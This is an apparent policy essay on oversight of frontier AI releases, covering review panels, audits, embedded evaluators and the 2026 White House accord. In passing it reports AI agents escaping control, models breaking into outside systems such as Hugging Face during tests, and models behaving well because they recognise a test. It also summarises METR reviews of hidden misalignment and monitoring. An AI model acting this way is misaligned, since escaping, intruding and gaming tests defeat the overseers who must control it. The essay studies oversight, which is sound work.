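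Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a private body can enforce rules itself. Congress gave a private Horseracing Authority the power to investigate, impose fines and sue. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026) reports that one court ruled against that enforcement power in June. The Federal Trade Commission could reverse a penalty, but usually only after it had taken effect. Another court upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al*, reasoning that the commission has the final say. By September, the losing sides in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to step in.

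An AI panel that could halt a release at once, with an appeal afterwards, would raise the same problem. It would be safer for the panel to recommend a halt and for an on-call official to order it. The European Court of Justice set a similar limit in 1958, when it ruled in *Meroni* that European authorities could give outside bodies clearly defined executive tasks but not wide discretion. These limits also matter for proposals to license private verifiers of AI systems, but they don't stop a company from setting up a panel to review its own products.

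Congress can't exempt a body from constitutional limits just by calling it private. The Supreme Court has treated the rail company Amtrak as part of the government, whatever the statute called it, because the government created it and controls its board. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that the directors of any private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers, by default by the president with the Senate's consent. If the courts agree, a panel that chooses its own members could advise on AI releases but not rule on them.

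### OpenAI's proposal for a federal evaluator

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the centre's findings along with a response to them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

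In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reviews the blueprint provision by provision. Khan thinks that an evaluator with no power to withhold permission is "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". The deadline weakens the evaluator further by allowing a model to be released just because the evaluator is too busy. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. Drug regulation offers a precedent, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for its reviews but a drug isn't approved just because the agency misses one.

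There is a case for OpenAI's design. Khan accepts that it is reasonable not to want a single government censor between a company and its customers, and thinks that publicity and the threat of lawsuits would be workable for most of the framework. They are much less useful against a catastrophe such as an epidemic, which a lawsuit can't undo. The blueprint also says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules and safeguards, which fits awkwardly with giving the company the last word on the most important question about a particular model.

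The evaluator might not choose what it measures independently, either. OpenAI wants the centre to develop its methods with the companies it tests, including those for measuring how much AI has begun to speed up its own development. Khan points out that whoever defines that benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could enforce the industry's preferences. The companies know things the government needs, so it would be foolish to exclude them. Khan proposes that the centre publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over what they contain.

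OpenAI also wants the centre to certify private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so Khan asks why government staff couldn't do the assessments themselves. Hiring them would be the hard part, because a draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year, which would cover the computing more easily than the salaries of people AI companies also want to hire. Congress can override state laws much faster than anyone can develop tests for loss of control, so the blueprint could leave a period with neither working state rules nor a working federal evaluator.

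Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. This system deals better with the commitment problem, because a company under commercial pressure couldn't overrule the evaluator. But it gives more power to a body whose tests are still immature. The system would be easiest to defend for dangers that the tests can already measure, such as hacking.

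### Advisory, alerting and binding panels

An advisory panel answers a decision-maker's questions. An alerting panel can also raise concerns on its own initiative and ask the decision-maker to investigate. A binding panel's decisions take effect even if the leaders of the company or agency disagree.

The FDA's advisory committees have the longest record of the panels considered here. They vote in public on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and the agency then makes its own decision. Daval and colleagues (2023), in a study of drug committees from 2010 to 2021, found that the agency's actions matched 88% of votes. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also a third of those they voted against. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that from 2008 to 2015 the agency disagreed with 22% of recommendations, and was stricter than the committee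 in about three-quarters of those cases. The studies differ partly in which products and decisions they count. In both, the committees' advice usually matched the outcome, but we can't tell how often it changed the agency's decision, because the committees and the agency looked at the same trial data.

The agency's best-known departure from a committee's advice concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. One large trial suggested that it worked and another suggested that it didn't. In November 2020, the committee considered whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, reasoning instead that it removed a protein from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim,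 who later co-wrote the 2023 study.

The FDA acted within its powers, since the committee only advises. The vote still gave critics and Congress a clear public record to compare with the decision. But the agency could change the grounds for approval without asking the committee to vote again. An agency overseeing AI could avoid this weakness by letting its panel comment on the actual reasons for a release before the decision becomes final.

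A more recent advisory panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had a much narrower question. Anthropic published a new attack on some of the mathematics behind quantum-resistant encryption in November 2026, and the panel's cryptographers examined what it meant for systems in use. Their report, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), found that the attack didn't break two important American encryption standards. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant systems. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. This is a good division of labour, because the cryptographers could assess the attack without having any power over the standards. It is too early to know whether the group's reassurance was right.

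The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can tell governments what is known about AI, but it doesn't review particular models. The General Assembly appoints the members, which gives the panel broader international backing than any national body, though the United States voted against the first list of members.

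Under the AI Act, the EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The European Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, seek its restriction or withdrawal. The panel can also ask the Commission to get information from a developer. Because its members must be independent of AI companies, the panel can raise dangers that officials would rather ignore, but elected governments and the officials they appoint still decide what to do. This arrangement suits a field in which new dangers appear between scheduled reviews. It would work better if the Commission had to publish its reasons, with secret details removed, whenever it took no action on an alert.

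A binding panel needs the strongest authorisation, because its decisions take effect even when they are wrong. Its power can still be narrow. A panel that could stop a release for two weeks while an agency looked at new evidence would bind the developer but leave the final decision to the agency.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose five panel members vote on whether a model is dangerous. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All five are right in 32.77% of cases, exactly four in 40.96% and exactly three in 20.48%. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time, compared with 80% for any one member.

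Members of real panels usually rely on the same evidence, however. Suppose that in 10% of cases the evidence misleads every member, perhaps because the model recognised the test and behaved unusually well. If each member is still right 80% of the time overall, each must be right in 88.9% of the other cases (0.8 ÷ 0.9). The majority is then right in 98.85% of those other cases, and in 89.0% of all cases (0.9 × 98.85%). The panel makes nearly twice as many mistakes as before.

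Adding members hardly helps when they all rely on the same evidence. Fifteen independent members would be right 99.6% of the time, but fifteen who share evidence that is misleading in 10% of cases would be right just under 90% of the time, and no larger panel could exceed 90%. Halving the rate of misleading evidence to 5% would help more, raising the original five members to 92.1%. An agency with money to spare should therefore pay a second team to test the model with different methods before it pays ten more people to read the first team's report.

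Members can also mislead one another. The FDA has its committee members vote simultaneously so that nobody can copy the first few votes. An AI panel could go further by having members write down their estimates before they discuss the case. Discussion is still useful afterwards, because one member may have noticed a flaw in the test that the other four missed, and without discussion they would outvote that member.

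### How well experts forecast AI

A panel that reviews releases has to judge dangers that haven't happened yet, and experts' record at this is mixed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. The questions differ, but an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so a 69-year gap suggests that many answers depended on the wording.

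Experts also disagree widely about the worst outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, was about an eighth of that. Months of exchanging arguments did little to narrow the difference.

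The same tournament included questions about the near future, which the institute has since scored. Specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. It happened in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI benchmarks, although the specialists were less wrong. These errors are a reason to doubt anyone who is confident that a dangerous ability is many years away. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views of the long-term risk, so the specialists' better record doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

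A 2025 study by the institute is closer to what a release panel would do. Specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most didn't expect an AI to do this before 2030, but a test suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The specialists thought strong safeguards, including checks on orders of synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

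The specialists were badly wrong about when the ability would arrive. Nobody can yet say whether they were right about its effects, and waiting for an epidemic to find out would be dangerous. A panel can avoid some of this difficulty by testing the model under review rather than predicting what the next one will do. It should also record short-range forecasts, such as how many serious incidents a model will cause in six months, so that the agency can learn whose judgement to trust.

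### Choosing members and protecting their independence

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented panel that a company has created to check itself. In *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that the company was in crisis in 2018 and was deciding alone what billions of people could post. The board now has 20 members from around the world (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts and respond to its wider recommendations, but it needn't adopt those recommendations.

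Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or part. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, credits the Board with increasing transparency and having some influence on Meta's policies. For example, the Board made Meta restore an anti-scam video by the Taiwanese authorities.

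The 75% figure is hard to interpret because it is the Board's own count and a company can adopt the easy recommendations and reject the expensive ones. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the Board has avoided the hardest questions and provided no meaningful way to measure its impact. Obeying a Board ruling on a single post also costs Meta very little. Withholding its best model on a panel's orders might cost an AI company billions, so Meta's compliance is only weak evidence that an AI company would comply.

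Meta chose many of the first members of its Oversight Board, which now recruits its own. A founding member, writing in Just Security, considers self-recruitment essential to the Board's independence, and also wants fewer lawyers and more people from outside North America and Europe. For a company's panel, self-selection is clearly better than letting the company choose. It suits a public panel much less well, because members who pick their own successors don't answer to anyone voters can remove. Tucker's alternative is a "dual key", which stops a single politician from filling a committee with allies. For example, a minister could nominate members and a legislative committee could confirm them.

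A sponsor can also control a panel through its funding. Meta is the only contributor to the trust that pays for the Board. The founding member says this hasn't compromised the Board's independence, but still wants an industry-wide fund. According to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, Meta's investment has been dwindling, and the company has so far declined to go ahead with the Board's plan to work with other companies. A sponsor that can gradually cut a panel's funding doesn't have to overrule it. Yoshino and Lemos therefore recommend irrevocable funding for AI panels, along with fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause.

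Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, also draws on experience as a Board member to assess what oversight of AI would require. The title recalls Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The method works only if the company can't untie itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the company's directors, which is a much larger power than deciding on posts. But Yoshino and Lemos note that its trustees serve one-year terms, its governing agreement isn't public, and shareholders can override it in ways that few people understand. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters after the company's November share sale, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

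A body with the formal power to make a decision may still be unable to enforce it. Stokel-Walker recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors responsible were leaving the board. Whether or not the dismissal was wise, the board's legal right to make it wasn't enough to sustain it. A panel that may have to stop a popular product needs support outside the company, such as a regulator that will enforce its decision.

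Conflicts of interest are especially hard to avoid in AI because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Excluding them all would leave a panel that is independent but easy to fool. Khan recommends recusal rules, which would keep members out of cases involving a former employer, and cooling-off periods for people moving between government and industry. There are only about five frontier developers, and a former OpenAI engineer could still review the other four. But an engineer who still owns OpenAI shares may gain from a decision against a rival, so members should sell any shares in former employers before they join.

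Tucker recommends long, staggered terms, so that no government can replace a whole committee at once. But long terms are poorly suited to a fast-moving technology. The EU's panel has two-year renewable terms, which keep its expertise current but give members a reason to please the Commission that reappoints them. A sensible compromise would be a single four-year term, with a quarter of the seats changing each year. Members could not be reappointed, and new specialists could join every year.

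A panel should also publish its votes and dissenting members' reasons, leaving out dangerous technical details. An agency that reads only "the panel supports release" can't tell a unanimous decision from a 3–2 split. If the two dissenters are the only members who ran their own tests, their view may deserve more weight than the majority's.

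## How an audit is designed and who pays the auditor

A panel reviewing a model depends on evidence that mostly comes from the developer. An audit is meant to check that evidence, but audits vary so much that the phrase "has had an audit" means little. One auditor might spend a day reading a company's report, while another spends six months reading its staff's messages.

### The parts of an audit

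Every audit starts with a claim, such as OpenAI's claim that Control Room can cut off a research model within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor could order halts at random times and measure how long they take, and OpenAI might well pass. But an auditor who tested only that claim would have missed that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop its escaped agent in September.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The auditor also needs a standard, because two and a half hours is too slow only if a time limit has been set. The standard can be a law, normal industry practice or the company's own policy. The company's policy is a weak standard by itself, because the company can make it easy to meet by promising little.

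The auditor's independence and the consequences of the report matter as much as the testing. Suppose an auditor finds that only two people can order a halt at night. The auditor has a reason to play down the problem if the company can withhold the report and hire someone else next year. But if the report goes to a regulator that can suspend training, the company has a reason to fix the rota before the audit.

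Audit findings also go out of date, because a company can change a model or the software around it days after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, if the auditor approved a night rota with ten people on call and the company cuts it to two, the approval should end that day.

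### How much an auditor can conclude

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The system seems to have the properties the company claims, if that information is right | Yes, the best existing practice |
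| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and studies the company as well as its models | The company's main safety claims hold up, with less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes few of the company's statements for granted and examines its systems and procedures in depth | The claims hold up across the company, though a determined deception might still escape | No |
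| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, with methods that work even if the company tries to cheat | The company is not hiding anything that would change the conclusion | No |

The levels don't measure how safe a company is. An AAL-4 audit could show with great certainty that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, so a public body that relies on an audit still relies partly on the developer's honesty. That may be acceptable for a small chatbot update, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty in which rival countries agree to limit training, because each would expect the other to cheat.

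Several of the paper's authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate models and would gain from a larger market for audits. These authors also know better than most people how little evaluators get to see.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without explaining what this means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels and match them to the standards that the Code mentions:

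- **AL1 ("best practice"):** Evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but get minimal information about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2 ("the state of the art"):** Evaluators can see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. They also get substantial information, for instance about the company's own test results. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
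- **AL3 ("more innovative"):** Evaluators can inspect the model's inner workings in full, retrain it for their tests and read comprehensive information about it. This might suit a step change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluators' results.

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with AL1 access who tries 300 times has a 97% chance of seeing no dangerous instructions. An evaluator with AL2 access can look at the model's output probabilities and may notice that a dangerous answer is possible before one appears. An evaluator with AL3 access can retrain the model to stop refusing and test what it can do, as a criminal could after stealing the weights.

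The time evaluators get also affects what they can test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas some evaluations last more than 20 working days. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have but can't do much to design new ones for an ability they didn't expect.

The Code's wording allows "appropriate" access to mean any of these standards, so a developer can argue for the lowest. By Charnock and colleagues' criterion, evaluators may need AL3 access whenever a release decision depends on their results, yet they often get only AL1.

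Companies reasonably worry about leaks. An evaluator who works for several rivals could accidentally pass on secrets, and a dishonest one could misuse a model that has no safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these dangers with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Those methods seem sufficient for documents. The weights of a dangerous model need stronger protection, but evaluators can run most tests without taking a copy of them.

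### What changed when polluters stopped paying their auditors

Even an auditor with perfect access may prefer not to find problems. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. It had an obvious conflict of interest, but we can't tell from this case how much difference the money made, because Andersen might have missed the fraud anyway.

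*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested a new way to assign, pay and check auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 such plants for a new system that ran for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more.

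Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors falsified them so that plants would pass.

These figures make a favourable report almost worthless as evidence. Auditors cleared 93% of the plants, but only 41% were within the limit. Even if the auditors cleared every plant within the limit, only 44% of the plants they cleared were within it (41 ÷ 93). A favourable report should therefore have raised a regulator's confidence that a plant was within the limit by at most three percentage points, from 41% to 44%.

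Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, which gave them good reason to pollute less.

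This experiment provides the best causal evidence on auditors' incentives. The plants that got the new system were chosen at random, so the results can't be due to cleaner plants choosing stricter auditors. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because it introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together.

More inspections alone did much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, describes an experiment in which the regulator visited some plants far more often, but those plants complied only slightly better. The regulator mostly punished extreme polluters, and it found fewer of them on the extra visits, which it had to make at random, than on visits to plants it chose itself.

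### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

There are few frontier developers and not many more organisations that can evaluate their models. A public body could still keep a list of qualified evaluators, pick one at random for each major release, and pay it from a levy on all the developers. A developer could object to an evaluator with a real conflict of interest, but it couldn't keep rejecting evaluators until it got a friendly one.

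Repeat checks would be easier to arrange, and few would be needed. If a second team repeats one test in ten, chosen at random, and an auditor has falsified 20 results, there is an 88% chance that the team will repeat at least one of the falsified tests (1 − 0.9²⁰). That risk should deter an auditor who expects to work in the field for years.

However, many judgements about AI, unlike smokestack readings, have no right answer. It is much easier for a second team to show that an auditor misreported a test than that the auditor avoided an awkward question. AI evaluators are also more likely to accept a narrow task and describe their findings politely than to invent results. The company should therefore not decide what the auditor examines, even if someone else pays the fee.

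Brundage and colleagues want people to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They propose an "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation.

One model for overseeing AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect accounting firms. American companies still pay their own auditors, although independent directors now do the hiring. The board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower, but the finding still suggests that AI auditors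 would need similar inspection.

### When a company's own staff act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. These engineers often know the aircraft better than any official could. American airlines had an excellent safety record for years under this system, which is a serious argument for it.

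Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. A US House committee's final report in 2020 found that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software switched on by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't share this with the FAA. The committee also found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of safety concerns and didn't pass them on.

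Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA could have overruled Boeing at any time, but it couldn't object to a danger it hadn't heard about.

The crashes show that a regulator can keep all of its legal power and still lose control of a decision because the people who report to it depend on the company. They don't show that such delegation usually fails. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and gave those employees the right to speak directly to FAA staff.

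Safety teams at AI companies have similar knowledge and the same dependence on their employer, but no legal duty to represent a regulator. A law could give them that duty, but it would work only if they could report a problem to officials without asking their managers and without losing their jobs.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Six METR employees have been working inside Anthropic since October 15. According to 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they have company computers, a place to work, and access to almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may tell readers whether Anthropic required any redactions and whether an important finding depended on the redacted material.

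Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. It has held early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's model broke into in July.

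That break-in is a good argument for having evaluators inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have prevented it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning a model. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator and has since become one at OpenAI, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But it is right about the break-in, since no release was planned.

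An auditor can also prompt a company to check itself more thoroughly. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

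Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have found it so soon if it hadn't had to prepare for METR's evaluation. The episode also shows that an embedded evaluator who relies on the company to assemble the files can miss whatever the company has overlooked.

Some critics doubt that this arrangement is a real check. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The arrangement does well on access and publication when judged by the same questions as the Gujarat auditors, but badly on selection, because Anthropic chose METR. No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR or to act on an unfavorable report.

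Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw.

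Gyges goes too far in accusing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to sabotage oversight, because the essay offers no evidence of his intentions. But it rightly objects to his comparison with bank supervisors, since Anthropic can end METR's access and a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Ending access after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. METR would have less protection if a company quietly declined to renew the arrangement a year later.

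### What METR found, and what it couldn't find

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report are the best evidence of what such a check can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misalignment in numbered claims, including that the models probably don't have strong abilities they could use in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

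In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

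An outsider with only the published report could not have known about those examples, so the review gave the public new information. METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, the next model may not be safe, and a panel that read only the conclusion "risk is low" would be badly prepared for it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older terms than the six embedded staff. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review. But they couldn't search for problems that Anthropic hadn't written about. If a model had been misbehaving in a way that nobody at the company had noticed, the internal report would have looked the same. METR wasn't confident that its methods would have detected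 a higher risk.

METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger of models speeding up AI research. Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so we can't say that better access produced the more specific criticism.

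If an auditor thinks a company may have crossed its own threshold and the company disagrees, the company's view prevails, though the auditor can persuade or embarrass it. In May, METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Anthropic's willingness to do so is a good sign, though revising a report is much easier than delaying a model.

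A single auditor can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape the companies' control. An auditor who has seen four monitoring systems can recognise an unusually weak one more easily than someone who has seen only one.

### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

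OpenAI signed agreements with its four embedded assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations. But the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

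Using four assessors has an advantage over relying on METR alone because they use different methods and so are less likely to make the same mistake. But if each studies only its own part, nobody may be able to judge the whole company. For example, one assessor might find that the monitoring works and another that the model rarely misbehaves, without anyone checking whether staff respond to the alarms.

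The White House accord of September 29 extends outside checks to six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems. The committee is useful because managers under review can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them.

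President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

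The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. This timing could be useful if the auditors help identify what the standards should cover, but an auditor who helps write a standard is poorly placed to criticise it later. Because the standards are internal, each company can also set an easier or harder test for its auditor to apply than its rivals do.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's biggest gap is that it doesn't specify who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could meet the commitment by hiring the firm that designed its controls to assess them and giving it a narrow task. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that auditors who do the work properly need rules to stop those who don't from undercutting them. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment, and both commentaries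 come from people who would benefit from formal standards. However, their concern is consistent with what happened in Gujarat, where auditors in this kind of market gave customers the reports they wanted.

Starting with an accord is defensible. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, much faster than Congress could have passed a law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. If auditors work out good methods in 2027, a later law can adopt them. But the accord could take away the pressure to pass a law, especially since Trump opposes federal legislation.

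### Audits in law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use outside assessors, and to disclose, when they release a new frontier model, how far such assessors were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require an independent audit, so a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider examined its model. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

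The law still makes a later audit easier because it turns a company's promises into public statements that an auditor can check. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, though a public finding that it had misled people might harm it more. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models.

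Proposals such as the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers. In a typical scheme, a public authority licenses private organisations to certify developers against a standard. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Such schemes combine public authority with private expertise, and verifiers can update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

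Developers usually choose their own verifier, which weakens the system. A company will pay well for a certificate that protects it from lawsuits, and verifiers will be tempted to compete by being lenient. The authority could revoke the licence of a verifier whose certified models keep causing harm, but it can't wait for a record of catastrophes to build up. It would do better to assign the verifiers itself and repeat some of their tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Automated tests, if reliable enough, could make the repeats cheaper.

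### When an audit adds to a decision's legitimacy

An audit can show that a company told the truth about a model, but even an AAL-4 audit can't show that the company had the right to release it. METR can check Anthropic's estimate and reasoning and agree that a risk is low, but neither organization has any authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

An audit adds most when it serves someone with the authority to decide whether a model is released. Suppose a legislature forbids the release of models above a certain risk threshold. An agency picks an auditor at random, the auditor reports to the agency, and the agency must either act on a bad finding or explain publicly why it won't. The agency then no longer relies on the developer's word alone. The auditor needs enough access and independence to be believed, but doesn't need the authority to decide.

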